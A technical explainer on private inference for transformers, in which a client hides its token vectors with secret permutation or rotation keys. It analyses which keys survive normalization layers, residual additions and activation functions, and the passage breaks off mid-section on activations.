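# Which Secret Permutations and Rotations a Transformer Can Compute Under

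## Background: a transformer block, a secret key and a server that computes without it

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind today's large language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up each token in an embedding table to get a vector of several hundred to several thousand numbers. It passes these vectors through a stack of identically structured blocks, then scores every token in its vocabulary and uses the scores to choose the next token of the answer. Large models need hardware that few people own, so most users send their text to somebody else's server, whose operator can read it.

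Cryptography lets a server compute on data without seeing it, but this can take a lot of time and network traffic. *STIP* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that one such system, CipherGPT, needs over 25 minutes and 90 GiB of traffic to produce a single token from GPT-2, a small model by current standards. A method that needs much less of both is to scramble the vectors with a secret matrix, alter the model's weights to match, and let the server run the altered model at its usual speed. Whether this gives the right answer depends on the operations inside the model, because some of them give wrong results on scrambled input, and changing the weights can't fix this.

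### The client, the server and the key

The schemes build on split inference, in which the client keeps the embedding table, looks up tokens locally and sends the server only the resulting vectors. This alone protects very little, because the embedding tables of open models are public and the server's operator can match each incoming vector to the nearest row. Yukhimchuk, Shulga and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy from Symmetry*, tried this on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B models that they had fine-tuned on medical abstracts, and found the right token among the ten best candidates at more than 35% of positions. When the client multiplied the vectors by a secret rotation, the attacks they tried reached at most 1.3%. Part of that drop comes from the fine-tuning, which had moved the client's private weights away from the public ones.

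The secret matrix is the key. The client downloads an open model, draws a key, multiplies it into the weights once and uploads the result. For each prompt, the client looks up the embeddings, multiplies them by the key and sends them to the server. The server runs all the blocks and returns scrambled vectors. The client then removes the key, computes the vocabulary scores with a matrix it has kept locally, and picks the next token. It sends that token's vector to the server in the same way, so a reply of a hundred tokens takes about a hundred round trips. Because the key is multiplied into the uploaded weights, changing it requires the client to alter and upload the weights again.

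Yukhimchuk and colleagues assume an "honest-but-curious" server, one that follows the protocol while its operator tries to infer the text from everything that passes through it. Yuan and colleagues make the same assumption but add a third party, a developer who owns the weights, draws the keys and gives users only the input and output keys. The developer must not collude with the server. Who holds the weights and keys affects secrecy a good deal but does not change the algebra.

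That algebra predates its use for privacy; *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) traces it to Hecht-Nielsen's 1990 work on renumbering a network's hidden neurons without changing what the network computes. *Secure Transformer Inference Protocol* (Yuan, Zhang and Li, 2023) used such renumberings as keys for private inference, and *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) used rotations to shrink models by removing coordinates. According to *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (Jokar, 2026), most competitive research methods for quantization (storing a model's numbers in four bits or so) now begin with a transform of this kind. *Functional Invariants to Watermark Large Transformers* (2023) and *TokenMark* (2024) use permutations to mark a model's owner. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues,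 2025) and *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (2026) use the same symmetries to align separately trained models before combining them.

### One block, written out

Write X for the table of token vectors, with n rows, one per token, and d columns, one per coordinate. In LLaMA2-7b, d is 4,096. Vectors are rows here, so weight matrices multiply from the right. A pre-norm block, the layout that Jokar calls "now-standard", turns X into Y in two steps:

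```
H = X + Attn(Norm(X))
Y = H + FFN(Norm(H))
```

Each step normalizes a copy of the table, passes the copy through a sublayer and adds the result back to the table. This running table, which every sublayer reads from and adds to, is called the residual stream. The original 2017 transformer instead normalized after each addition, and some papers on secret keys still describe their main scheme on that layout.

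Norm works on one row x at a time. In the form called RMSNorm it divides the row by its root mean square, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor, the gain g_j:

```
RMSNorm(x)_j = g_j · x_j / sqrt( (x_1² + ... + x_d²)/d + ε )
```

The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. LayerNorm, the older form, first subtracts the row's mean from every coordinate and adds a learned offset at the end.

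Attention is the only place where information moves between tokens. With N for the normalized table, each of the h attention heads has its own small weight matrices:

```
Q_i = N W_Q,i      K_i = N W_K,i      V_i = N W_V,i
A_i = softmax( Q_i K_i^T / sqrt(d_k) + M )
Attn(N) = A_1 V_1 W_O,1 + ... + A_h V_h W_O,h
```

The rows of Q, K and V are called queries, keys and values. These keys are unrelated to the secret key. The exponent ^T denotes the transpose, which swaps a matrix's rows and columns, and d_k is the width of a head. The product Q_i K_i^T holds one score for every pair of tokens. The mask M sets the scores of later tokens to minus infinity, so that no token uses information from the tokens after it, and softmax turns each row of scores into nonnegative weights that sum to one. Many current models also use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which rotates the queries and keys by an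 angle that depends on the token's position before the scores are computed.

The feed-forward layer treats each token separately:

```
FFN(N) = φ(N W_1) W_2
```

W_1 expands the vector from d to m coordinates, φ applies the same fixed function to each coordinate separately (ReLU, for example, replaces negative numbers with zero), and W_2 maps the result back to d coordinates. Newer models often use a gated version, which replaces W_1 with two matrices and multiplies their outputs entry by entry. After the last block, one more normalization and a matrix W_vocab produce s scores, one for each token in the vocabulary.

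### Permutations, sign flips and rotations

A key is a d-by-d matrix T, and the server receives XT in place of X. Four families of matrices will come up, each containing the one before it. The examples list each matrix row by row.

| Family | Symbol | Example for d = 2 | (3, 4) becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation matrices | S_d | [0, 1], [1, 0] | (4, 3) |
| Signed permutations | B_d | [0, 1], [−1, 0] | (−4, 3) |
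| Orthogonal matrices | O(d) | [0.6, 0.8], [−0.8, 0.6] | (−1.4, 4.8) |
| Invertible matrices | GL(d) | [2, 0], [1, 1] | (10, 4) |

A permutation matrix has exactly one 1 in each row and each column and zeros elsewhere, so it only reorders coordinates. In a signed permutation, any of the 1s may be −1 instead. An orthogonal matrix Q satisfies QQ^T = I, where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. Orthogonal matrices are the rotations and reflections, and they preserve lengths and angles. The first three results in the table all have length 5, like (3, 4). An invertible matrix T only needs an inverse T^-1 that undoes it, so it can change lengths, and the last result in the table has length 10.8.

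Each family is a group, meaning that the product of any two members and the inverse of any member also belong to it. S_d has d! members and B_d has 2^d · d!, so for d = 2 there are two permutations and eight signed permutations, while there are infinitely many orthogonal matrices. At d = 4,096, d! has about 13,000 digits, which prevents an operator from guessing the permutation but does not prevent other attacks. An operator who obtains a single prompt in both plain and permuted form can usually recover the permutation by matching the columns one by one, as Yuan and colleagues point out.

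### Coordinates, tokens, vocabulary

"Permuting the input" can mean three different things. Multiplying X from the right by a d-by-d permutation reorders the coordinates inside each vector, in the same way for every token. Multiplying from the left by an n-by-n permutation reorders the tokens and leaves each vector intact. Here are three tokens with two coordinates each:

```
original     coordinates     tokens
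             reordered       reordered
1  2         2  1            5  6
3  4         4  3            1  2
5  6         6  5            3  4
```

Finally, an s-by-s permutation acts on the vocabulary. If the client or developer shuffles the columns of W_vocab, the server computes the correct scores without being told which word each score belongs to. Yuan and colleagues do this at the output but advise against shuffling the input in the same way. The client would send each input token as a one-hot vector, which is all zeros except for a 1 at the token's place in the vocabulary. A shuffled one-hot vector is still one-hot, so the result is a substitution cipher in which every occurrence of a word gets the same false label.

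Shuffling the tokens of a short prompt hides little, since five tokens have only 120 possible orders. But left multiplication by any n-by-n matrix A passes through a linear layer without changing the weights, because (AX)W = A(XW). Belikov and Fedotov (2026), in *Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)*, use this to draw a fresh invertible A for every batch, which is possible because no weight depends on A. Their A mixes tokens together instead of only reordering them, so attention scores computed on the mixed tokens would be wrong. They therefore send out only the large matrix products of the attention layer and run most of the remaining operations in a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of the hardware that the operator cannot look into. A key that acts on the coordinates stays fixed for as long as the uploaded weights do, but the server might be able to run the whole model under it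 without a trusted environment.

### Invariant, equivariant, and what a server needs

A function f is invariant under a key T if f(xT) = f(x), so the key does not change the result. It is equivariant under T if f(xT) = f(x)T, so the result is scrambled in the same way as the input and the client can unscramble it. The length of a vector is invariant under every orthogonal matrix. ReLU is equivariant under permutations, since replacing negative numbers with zero and then reordering gives the same result as reordering first.

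Most layers are not equivariant when their weights are fixed. For example, a linear layer with W = [1, 0], [2, 1] maps the input x = (3, 4) to xW = (11, 4). If we swap the input coordinates, the layer returns (10, 3) instead of the swapped output (4, 11). If we also replace W with P^-1 W P = [1, 2], [0, 1], where P is the swap, the input (4, 3) gives (4, 11).

Xu, Xiang and colleagues (2023), in *Permutation Equivariance of Transformers and Its Applications*, prove both halves of this for transformers. Reordering the tokens commutes with an unmasked transformer as it stands. Reordering the coordinates does not, and works only after a matching permutation of the weights. For private inference the weaker property is enough: there must be an adjusted layer f', with the same operations in the same order and only the numbers in its weights changed, such that

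```
f'(xT) = f(x)S
```

for some key S, which may or may not equal T. The requirement that the operations stay the same is essential. Without it any key would work, because one could hand the server T^-1 as an extra step, and with it the secret. The key may reach the server only as a factor inside products with other matrices.

The keys T for which an operation meets this condition form its compatible group. Ashkboos and colleagues introduced the term computational invariance for the corresponding property of a whole model. A model has this property if transforming its activations and adjusting its weights to match leaves its output unchanged.

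### What linear layers absorb, and what they leave

For a linear layer the condition holds for every invertible T and S:

```
(xT)(T^-1 W S) = x (T T^-1) W S = (xW)S
```

The server stores the product T^-1 W S as one matrix and does not see the separate factors. If the layer has a bias b, it becomes bS. With the invertible example from the table, T = [2, 0], [1, 1], the input (3, 4) becomes (10, 4), and T^-1 W for the same W as above is [0.5, 0], [1.5, 1]. Multiplying (10, 4) by this matrix gives (11, 4), the original output. T and S can differ in size, since W may map d coordinates to m. The compatible group of a linear layer is therefore all of GL(d), and a model made only of linear layers would work with any invertible key. Such a model would also collapse into a single matrix and be useless as a language model. The restrictions on the key must come from the non-linear operations and the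 additions.

Each sublayer's output is added to the residual stream, so with the block's operations as they stand, every sublayer must return its output under the same key T as the stream, from the first block to the last. Suppose the stream holds x = (3, 4) and a sublayer contributes u = (2, 0), so the sum should be (5, 4). If both arrive swapped, the server adds (4, 3) and (0, 2) and gets (4, 5), the swapped sum. If only x arrives swapped, it gets (6, 3), which cannot be reordered into (5, 4). *ConQuR* (2026), a quantization method, accordingly shares one rotation of the residual stream across all blocks. The matrices that write to the stream, W_O and W_2, take a factor T on the right, and those that read from it take T^-1 on the left.

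The first matrix of each sublayer cancels T and the last one puts it back, so T never meets the activation function or the softmax. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point for pruning, the removal of parts of a model, where T alone is enough. T alone is not enough for privacy. If the server multiplies the scrambled table by T^-1 W_1, it gets N W_1 unscrambled. W_1 normally has more columns than rows, so an operator who knows the public weights can then solve for N. The client therefore has to apply a second key S to the inner coordinates by uploading T^-1 W_1 S, and S has to pass through φ. Queries, keys and values need inner keys for the same reason, and those have to pass through the attention scores. T still has to pass through the normalization before it reaches any weight matrix that could cancel it.

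## The residual stream: which keys pass through normalization

Two operations, addition and normalization, act on the residual stream before any weight matrix can cancel the key T. The additions determine how many different keys one model can have, and the normalization at the start of each sublayer determines what kind of matrix a key can be.

### One key for the whole stream

The earlier example, in which only one of two added vectors arrived swapped, is a case of a general rule. If the stream holds x under a key T, a sublayer returns u under a key S, and the client wants the sum under a key R, the keys must satisfy

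```
xT + uS = (x + u)R,     that is,     x(T − R) + u(S − R) = 0
```

for every pair x, u that occurs. If x and u could take any values, setting u to zero would give T = R, and setting x to zero would give S = R. In a real model u depends on x, but the conclusion still follows as soon as 2d of the joined vectors (x, u) are linearly independent, because a matrix that sends 2d independent vectors of length 2d to zero is itself zero. The sum is then the x of the next sublayer, so one key runs from the embeddings to the last block.

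Ashkboos and colleagues ran into this restriction in SliceGPT, where the rotation has to gather most of the variation in the coordinates that the method keeps. Their main theorem uses one rotation for the whole model, but they found that the activations of different blocks do not line up, so each needs a rotation of its own. They therefore put an extra matrix on the skip path, the route by which the stream bypasses a sublayer. If l counts the sublayers, the server computes

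```
(X Q_l)(Q_l^T Q_(l+1)) = X Q_(l+1)
```

and adds the sublayer's output, which the adjusted W_O or W_2 already returns under Q_(l+1).

The skip path has no weight matrix, so the client cannot merge the extra matrix into an existing one. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) counts the extra matrix as a new operation, and adding it breaks the rule that only the numbers in the weights may change. It also takes up memory. In LLaMA2-7b, which has 32 blocks with two additions in each, the skip matrices would hold about a billion numbers at full width. This is acceptable in SliceGPT because it then deletes coordinates from these matrices too.

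The larger problem for secrecy is that the server holds Q_l^T Q_(l+1) in the clear. Its operator can compute Q_1^T Q_l for every l by multiplying neighbouring skip matrices, since (Q_1^T Q_2)(Q_2^T Q_3) = Q_1^T Q_3. Multiplying X Q_l on the right by the inverse of that product gives X Q_1. The operator can then put all activations under one key, so 64 different rotations are no harder to break than one.

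### RMSNorm without gains

Leave the gains out for now and write N(x) = x / r(x), where r(x) = sqrt(‖x‖²/d + ε) and ‖x‖² is the sum of the squared coordinates. For an orthogonal matrix Q,

```
‖xQ‖² = x Q Q^T x^T = x x^T = ‖x‖²
r(xQ) = r(x)
N(xQ) = xQ / r(x) = N(x)Q
```

Every orthogonal key passes through RMSNorm, and the output has the same key as the input. The constant ε doesn't change this, because RMSNorm adds it to a squared length, which orthogonal keys preserve.

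No other kind of key passes. Suppose N(xT) = N(x)S for all x. N changes only the length of a vector, so xT and xS must point in the same direction for every x. This is possible only if T = cS for some positive number c, and then r(xT) = c·r(x). At x = 0 this equation reads √ε = c√ε, so c = 1. T therefore preserves all lengths, which makes it orthogonal. (A client who may also change ε to c²ε can scale the whole stream by c, but that hides only one number.)

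*DOTRESIZE* (Verma, Murray and Duh, 2025) presents a method for shrinking models by merging similar coordinates, and describes an extension from orthogonal to arbitrary invertible maps. It factors the map as T = QR, with Q orthogonal and R triangular, sends only xQ through RMSNorm, and applies R T^-1 afterwards. When T is square and invertible, R cancels and R T^-1 equals Q^T, so the stream carries an ordinary orthogonal key and a client gains no additional keys. The factorization is useful in *DOTRESIZE* because the maps there reduce the width and have no exact inverse.

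### Gains: absorbed or left in place

RMSNorm with gains computes N(x)D, where D is the diagonal matrix with entries g_1, ..., g_d. Given a rotated input xQ, it computes N(x)QD. The correct result under the key would be N(x)DQ, but QD and DQ differ for most rotations.

In a pre-norm model the remedy is simple. A weight matrix W always follows the normalization, so the client sets the gains to 1 and replaces W with DW. This is gain absorption. The client then adds the key and uploads Q^T D W. Take x = (3, 4), gains 2 and 1, the matrix W = [1, 0], [2, 1] and the rotation Q = [0.6, 0.8], [−0.8, 0.6] from the table of key families:

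```
original:   N(x) = (0.85, 1.13)       DW     = [2, 0], [2, 1]             result (3.96, 1.13)
under Q:    N(xQ) = (−0.40, 1.36)     Q^T DW = [−0.4, −0.8], [2.8, 0.6]   result (3.96, 1.13)
```

The gains of the attention normalization go into W_Q, W_K and W_V of every head, and those of the normalization before the feed-forward layer go into W_1, or into both input matrices if the layer is gated. The gains of the final normalization go into W_vocab, which the client keeps. Quantization methods absorb gains in the same way. *ConQuR* absorbs them before merging its rotation into the weights. *QuaRot* (2024), which rotates models so that they stay accurate when rounded to four bits, states that it assumes the pre-norm layout. Absorption is unnecessary if all the gains of a normalization are equal, because a multiple of the identity commutes with every matrix. ConjFormer, a private-inference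 scheme, retrains models to use the same gain for every coordinate of a normalization.

Far fewer keys remain if the gains stay where they are and the output must carry the same key as the input. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, works out this case. Sweeney's interest is in tools that refer to individual coordinates, such as lists of important neurons, which stop making sense once a rotation has mixed each coordinate with all the others. Let G be an orthogonal key, and let D' be the diagonal matrix of adjusted gains. Then N(xG)D' must equal N(x)DG for all x, and since N(xG) = N(x)G,

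```
G D' = D G,     entry by entry:     G_ij · g'_j = g_i · G_ij
```

Wherever G_ij is not zero, the new gain g'_j must equal the old gain g_i. If column j of G had non-zero entries in both row i and row k, then g_i and g_k would both equal g'_j. So if all the gains are distinct, each column has only one non-zero entry. Because G is orthogonal, that entry is 1 or −1, so G is a signed permutation. Conversely, every signed permutation passes through normalization if the client reorders the gains along with the coordinates. The gains keep their signs because the sign flip is already applied to the activation.

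A model applies many normalizations to one stream, and the equation must hold for all of them, so G^T D G must be diagonal for every gain matrix D. G can therefore mix coordinates i and k only if their gains agree in every normalization. Sweeney checked the stored gains of five public models. In Llama-3.2-1B, up to 345 of the 2,048 coordinates share the same gain within one normalization, so that normalization alone would allow rotations among those 345. But no two coordinates have matching gains in all 33 normalizations, and the same is true of the other four models, so the group for all five models is exactly B_d.

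However, a client could leave any non-zero gains D' in the uploaded normalization and still use an arbitrary rotation Q, by uploading D'^-1 Q^T D W as the next matrix. The output of the normalization then carries the key D^-1 Q D', which is usually not orthogonal, and the next matrix removes it. Keys are limited to B_d only when nothing adjustable follows the normalization, or when someone needs the coordinates to stay separate.

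Leaving permuted gains in place can also reveal the secret permutation. An open model's original gains are public, and the server holds the permuted ones. If no two coordinates have the same gains throughout the model, the operator can match each coordinate's list of gains to the public list and recover the permutation, though not the signs. The census that establishes B_d for the five models also shows that this attack would work on them.

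### Testing the signed permutations

Sweeney also ran the transformed models on five short prompts (or five images for a vision model), after applying random keys from the allowed group and adjusting the weights in 32-bit arithmetic. Sweeney recorded the largest change in any of the logits, the scores the model outputs.

| Model | Normalization | Keys | Largest change in a logit |
|---|---|---|---|
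| Llama-2-7B-chat | RMSNorm | signed permutations | 0.000128 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RMSNorm | signed permutations | 0.000101 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | RMSNorm | signed permutations | 0.0000858 |
| T5-small | RMSNorm type | signed permutations | 0.0000763 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RMSNorm | signed permutations | 0.0000744 |
| BERT-base | LayerNorm | permutations | 0.0000229 |
| ViT-B/16 | LayerNorm | permutations | 0.00000429 |
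| GPT-2 | LayerNorm | independent sign flips | 105.8 |

The small numbers are rounding errors. The change in GPT-2 is more than 800,000 times the largest of them, because LayerNorm does not allow independent sign flips. In another control, Sweeney added biases to the output matrices of TinyLlama's first block and left the biases untransformed, which changed the logits by 10.1. Any bias added to the stream must therefore be transformed by the key too. These tests confirm that the allowed keys work, but none of them used a rotation outside B_d on an RMSNorm model with its gains in place, so only the proof supports the claim that no larger set of keys works.

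### LayerNorm passes more than permutations

A rotation can change the mean that LayerNorm subtracts. Take x = (2, 0) and the rotation by 45 degrees, R = [0.71, 0.71], [−0.71, 0.71], and leave out ε, gains and offsets:

```
                           RMSNorm      LayerNorm
normalize, then rotate     (1, 1)       (1.41, 0)
rotate, then normalize     (1, 1)       (0, 0)
```

Rotating x = (2, 0) gives xR = (1.41, 1.41). Both coordinates equal the mean, so LayerNorm reduces the vector to (0, 0). If LayerNorm is applied before the rotation instead, it turns (2, 0) into (1, −1), which the rotation takes to (1.41, 0).

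From examples like this one it is tempting to conclude that LayerNorm allows only permutations. That is too narrow. Write **1** for the column of d ones. Multiplying a row by M = I − **11**^T/d subtracts its mean, so LayerNorm without gains is N(xM). A key Q passes if N(xQM) = N(xMQ) for all x, and because N maps different vectors to different results when ε is positive, this means QM = MQ. Subtracting Q from both sides leaves

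```
(Q1) 1^T = 1 (1^T Q)
```

The matrix on the left has identical columns, and the matrix on the right has identical rows. Since the two are equal, every entry is the same number c, so every row and every column of Q sums to c. Then Q**1** = c**1**, and since Q preserves lengths, c is 1 or −1. Conversely, any orthogonal Q that sends **1** to itself or to −**1** satisfies the equation. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* gives the same condition.

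The group therefore contains every rotation about the axis (1, 1, ..., 1). With two coordinates there is no room for such a rotation, and only the two permutations and their negatives remain. With three there is plenty. The matrix

```
        [  2/3   −1/3    2/3 ]
C   =   [  2/3    2/3   −1/3 ]
        [ −1/3    2/3    2/3 ]
```

is a circulant matrix: each row is the previous one shifted by one place. Its rows have length 1, are perpendicular to one another and sum to 1. It turns space by 60 degrees about the axis (1, 1, 1) and mixes all three coordinates. Take x = (1, 2, 6), whose mean is 3:

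```
subtract the mean, then apply C:     (−2, −1, 3)   →   (−3, 2, 1)
apply C, then subtract the mean:     (0, 5, 4)     →   (−3, 2, 1)
```

Both results have the same length, so LayerNorm divides them by the same number. C therefore passes through LayerNorm even though it is not a permutation.

The results above assume that the client has absorbed the gains into the next weight matrix and the offset into the next bias. If distinct gains stay in place and the output must carry the same key as the input, the argument about diagonal matrices applies again and leaves only signed permutations. The rows of the key must also all sum to 1 or all sum to −1, so every sign must be the same. The remaining keys are the permutations and their negatives, 2·d! in all, and the client must also reverse the sign of the offset for the negative ones. This is the LayerNorm half of Sweeney's theorem, and the usual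 statement about permutations is correct here, apart from the global sign.

Even some keys that are not orthogonal pass through LayerNorm. Adding the same number to every coordinate of a vector does not change LayerNorm's output (Jiang, Gu and colleagues, 2023, *Pre-RMSNorm and Pre-CRMSNorm Transformers*). A key could therefore compute a secret combination of the vector's coordinates and add the result to each coordinate. This protects nothing, because the operator can remove the added amount by subtracting the mean, just as LayerNorm does.

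### Folding the mean subtraction into earlier weights

A client who wants the whole of O(d) for a LayerNorm model can convert the model first. Jiang and colleagues start from the observation that a pre-norm model never uses the mean of the stream, since each sublayer and the final output step begin by subtracting it. The mean of the stream after an addition is the sum of the means before it. If the embeddings and all sublayer outputs have mean zero, the stream has mean zero everywhere. The client can arrange this in advance with the matrix M:

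```
embeddings  E → EM        output weights  W_O → W_O M,   W_2 → W_2 M        output biases  b → bM
```

The residual stream now has zero mean, so the server can run RMSNorm in place of LayerNorm with identical results. Ashkboos and colleagues convert OPT, an older family of language models with LayerNorm, this way before rotating it. The client then multiplies EM, W_O M and W_2 M by any orthogonal Q, and uploads Q^T D W for each matrix W that reads from the stream.

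*Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm* (Guo, Yue and colleagues, 2026) extends the conversion to other network designs. Its algorithm traces the inputs of each LayerNorm backwards through additions and multiplications by a constant. It succeeds if every path ends at a linear layer, which the client can adjust, or at a layer whose output already has mean zero. A concatenation or a non-linear function such as ReLU along the way prevents the conversion. The conversion also makes the server slightly faster. Guo and colleagues measured a gain of 2% to 12% for whole models, and Jiang and colleagues measured up to 10%.

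For secrecy the conversion achieves less than the step up to O(d) suggests. Describing an orthogonal matrix takes d(d − 1)/2 independent numbers, which is 294,528 for the smallest GPT-2, with d = 768. The orthogonal keys that LayerNorm allows without conversion already take 293,761. The difference is 767 numbers, and they describe the direction to which the key sends the all-ones vector. An operator can compute this direction from the uploaded weights:

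```
(W_O M Q)(Q^T 1) = W_O M 1 = 0
```

In general, Q^T**1** is the only direction that all the uploaded output matrices send to zero, even with an inner key on the left of W_O. So the operator can recover this direction up to sign, which is the only freedom the conversion added. A client with a LayerNorm model can therefore just as well keep LayerNorm and draw a random rotation about the all-ones axis. Jiang and colleagues use the same redundancy to save space, storing d − 1 coordinates of each zero-mean vector and recomputing the last one.

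### Six normalizations under a random rotation

Bouquet, Khodamoradi and colleagues (2026), in *KroQuant*, tested six normalizations. They drew one random orthogonal matrix R of size 64 and a random table X with 32 rows, then computed the largest difference between Norm(XR)R^T and Norm(X) for each normalization. This difference is zero if the normalization commutes with R.

| Normalization | Largest deviation | What depends on the coordinate axes |
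|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm | 0.0000017 | nothing |
| LayerNorm | 0.92 | subtracts the mean of the coordinates |
| BatchNorm | 1.3 | uses a separate mean and scale for each coordinate |
| GroupNorm | 2.1 | normalizes groups of coordinates separately |
| AdaLN | 4.2 | subtracts the mean and has variable gains |
| AdaRMSNorm | 4.4 | has variable gains |

AdaLN and AdaRMSNorm compute their gains from an additional input. Diffusion transformers, which generate images in many small steps, use AdaLN between blocks, and its gains change with each step. A fixed weight matrix cannot absorb a changing gain, so Bouquet and colleagues run their transforms as separate operations on every step. A server doing the same for a private client would have to hold the key.

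The sizes of the five larger numbers mean little, since they come from a single draw and depend on the scale of the gains. The test also had practically no chance of finding the rotations that LayerNorm allows, because a random rotation almost never maps the all-ones vector to itself or its negative. For LayerNorm, the matrix C is a counterexample to Bouquet and colleagues' conclusion that none of the five can absorb a transform that mixes coordinates.

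### A normalization after the sublayer

Everything so far relied on a weight matrix after each normalization. Some models have a second normalization at the end of a sublayer, directly before the addition:

```
H = X + N(U)D,     where U is the output of the sublayer
```

Under a key Q, the server computes N(UQ)D' = N(U)QD', but the residual stream should receive N(U)DQ. No weight matrix comes between the gain and the addition, so the client cannot correct the mismatch there. The client cannot move the gain back into W_O either, because normalization would remove the gain's effect on the vector's length. For U = (1, 1) and gains 2 and 1, the correct result is (2, 1), but normalizing (2, 1) gives (1.26, 0.63), which has the right direction but the wrong length, by a factor that varies from token to token. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* also concludes that a rotation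 does not preserve the function of such a model.

What remains is the condition QD' = DQ, this time with no way around it. Signed permutations satisfy it. Other orthogonal keys satisfy it only if they mix coordinates whose gains agree in all the normalizations of this kind. (If all the gains of each such normalization were equal, every rotation would pass again.)

Giving the server the full matrix Q^T D Q as an extra step in place of the gains would produce the right output, but it would also reveal the key. The matrix's eigenvectors, the directions it scales without turning, are the rows of Q, and its eigenvalues, the scaling factors, are the public gains. For gains 2 and 1 and the 45-degree rotation R, the matrix is [1.5, 0.5], [0.5, 1.5]. It doubles (0.71, 0.71) and leaves (−0.71, 0.71) unchanged, and these are the two rows of R. If the gains are distinct, an operator can learn every row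 this way, up to its sign.

The restriction affects models in wide use. *Algebraic Dead Directions in LayerNorm Transformers* (2026) lists Gemma 2, 3 and 4, Google's open models, as normalizing both before and after each sublayer, a layout known as sandwich normalization or Peri-LN. The first Gemma normalized only before each sublayer. Layer names in the code don't reliably show which layout a model has. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) warns that Llama and Qwen also contain a layer called "post_attention_layernorm", but in those models it is the ordinary normalization before the feed-forward layer. The same paper checked whether the recorded sublayer outputs of Gemma 2 add up to the change in the stream. The median relative error was 0.94 when the outputs were taken before the second normalization and 0.00000008 when they were taken after it.

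Sweeney's census of gains covers no Gemma model, so the gains in these models may not differ enough to limit the key to exactly B_d. Equal gains would widen the choice of keys only a little, since they allow rotations only among the coordinates that share a gain.

The original transformer layout, X → Norm(X + Attn(X)), has a similar problem because its normalization feeds both the next sublayer and the skip path. A client could absorb the gain into the sublayer's weights, but the skip path has no weights to absorb it. Sweeney proves that this layout allows the same signed permutations or, for LayerNorm, permutations with one global sign. BERT uses this layout, and its deviation in the table of logit tests is 0.0000229.

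### Dynamic Tanh

Zhu, Chen and colleagues, in *Transformers without Normalization*, replace the normalization altogether. Their Dynamic Tanh computes

```
DyT(x)_j = g_j · tanh(a · x_j) + b_j
```

with one learned number a for the whole layer and a gain and offset for each coordinate. The function tanh is nearly a straight line around zero and levels off at 1 and −1, so it limits extreme values much as normalization does, without computing any statistic of the vector. Zhu and colleagues trained LLaMA models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens, once with RMSNorm and once with Dynamic Tanh. The final training losses differed by at most 0.01, and the average scores on 15 tasks were the same.

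Permutations pass through tanh, and so do sign flips, because tanh is odd, meaning that tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). For these keys, the client reorders the gains and multiplies the offsets by the key. Rotations fail even after the client has absorbed the gains. With a = 1 and x = (2, 0), applying tanh and then rotating by 45 degrees gives (0.68, 0.68), while rotating first gives (0.89, 0.89).

Adjusting the neighbouring weights cannot fix this. Suppose that column j of a key T has two non-zero entries, p and q, in the rows of x_1 and x_2, and that all other coordinates are zero. The server computes tanh(a'(p·x_1 + q·x_2)), which would have to equal a weighted sum of tanh(a·x_1) and tanh(a·x_2) for all values of x_1 and x_2. This is impossible because tanh is curved, so the effect of changing x_1 depends on x_2 in the server's result but not in the weighted sum. Each column of T therefore has only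 one non-zero entry. All these entries must also have the same size, since the layer has only one number, a, to compensate for a change of scale. Apart from a common scale factor, the compatible group of Dynamic Tanh is B_d.

The following table gives the orthogonal keys that each design allows on the residual stream, with models that use it.

| Design | Models | Orthogonal keys allowed |
|---|---|---|
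| RMSNorm before each sublayer | Llama 2 and 3, Qwen2.5, Gemma 1 | all of O(d), with gains absorbed |
| LayerNorm before each sublayer | GPT-2, OPT | those that send **1** to **1** or −**1**, with gains absorbed; all of O(d) after conversion to RMSNorm |
| LayerNorm after each addition | BERT | permutations and one global sign, if the gains are distinct |
| RMSNorm before and after each sublayer | Gemma 2, 3 and 4 | signed permutations, if the gains after the sublayers are distinct |
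| Dynamic Tanh before each sublayer | the LLaMA versions of Zhu and colleagues | signed permutations |

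## Activation functions: why only permutations pass the feed-forward layer

The second key, which the client applies to the m hidden coordinates of the feed-forward layer, has to pass through the activation function φ. Rotations pass through RMSNorm because it changes only the length of a vector, but an activation function works on each coordinate separately, so almost no keys pass through it except those that reorder the coordinates.

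### The intertwiner group

Write z for the row of m numbers that enters φ. If the client multiplies W_1 on the right by a matrix A, the server computes φ(zA) instead of φ(z). The client can correct for this in W_2 if there is a fixed matrix B with

```
φ(zA) = φ(z)B     for every z
```

and then uploads B^-1 W_2 in place of W_2. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, call the invertible matrices A that have an invertible partner B the intertwiner group of φ. It is the compatible group of the activation function taken on its own.

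A determines B. If z is the i-th unit vector, then zA is row i of A. Stacking the equations for all m unit vectors gives φ(A) = φ(I)B, where φ acts on each entry. For ReLU, φ(I) = I, so B = ReLU(A).

Godfrey and colleagues computed the group for several functions. In their results below, P is any permutation matrix and Λ is a diagonal matrix.

| Activation | Matrices A that pass | Matching B |
|---|---|---|
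| Identity | all invertible matrices | A |
| ReLU | PΛ, with positive entries in Λ | A |
| LeakyReLU | PΛ, with positive entries in Λ | A |
| GeLU | P | A |
| Sigmoid | P | A |
| Gaussian bump, exp(−z²/2) | PΛ, with entries 1 or −1 in Λ | A without its minus signs |
| Power z^k, k at least 2 | PΛ, with non-zero entries in Λ | A with each entry raised to the power k |

LeakyReLU multiplies negative numbers by a small factor instead of replacing them with zero. GeLU, the activation function of GPT-2 and BERT, multiplies z by Φ(z), the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z. The sigmoid maps every number to a value between 0 and 1.

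### Why a curved function cannot mix coordinates

Apart from the identity, every function in the table allows only a permutation times a diagonal matrix. To see why, look at one output coordinate j:

```
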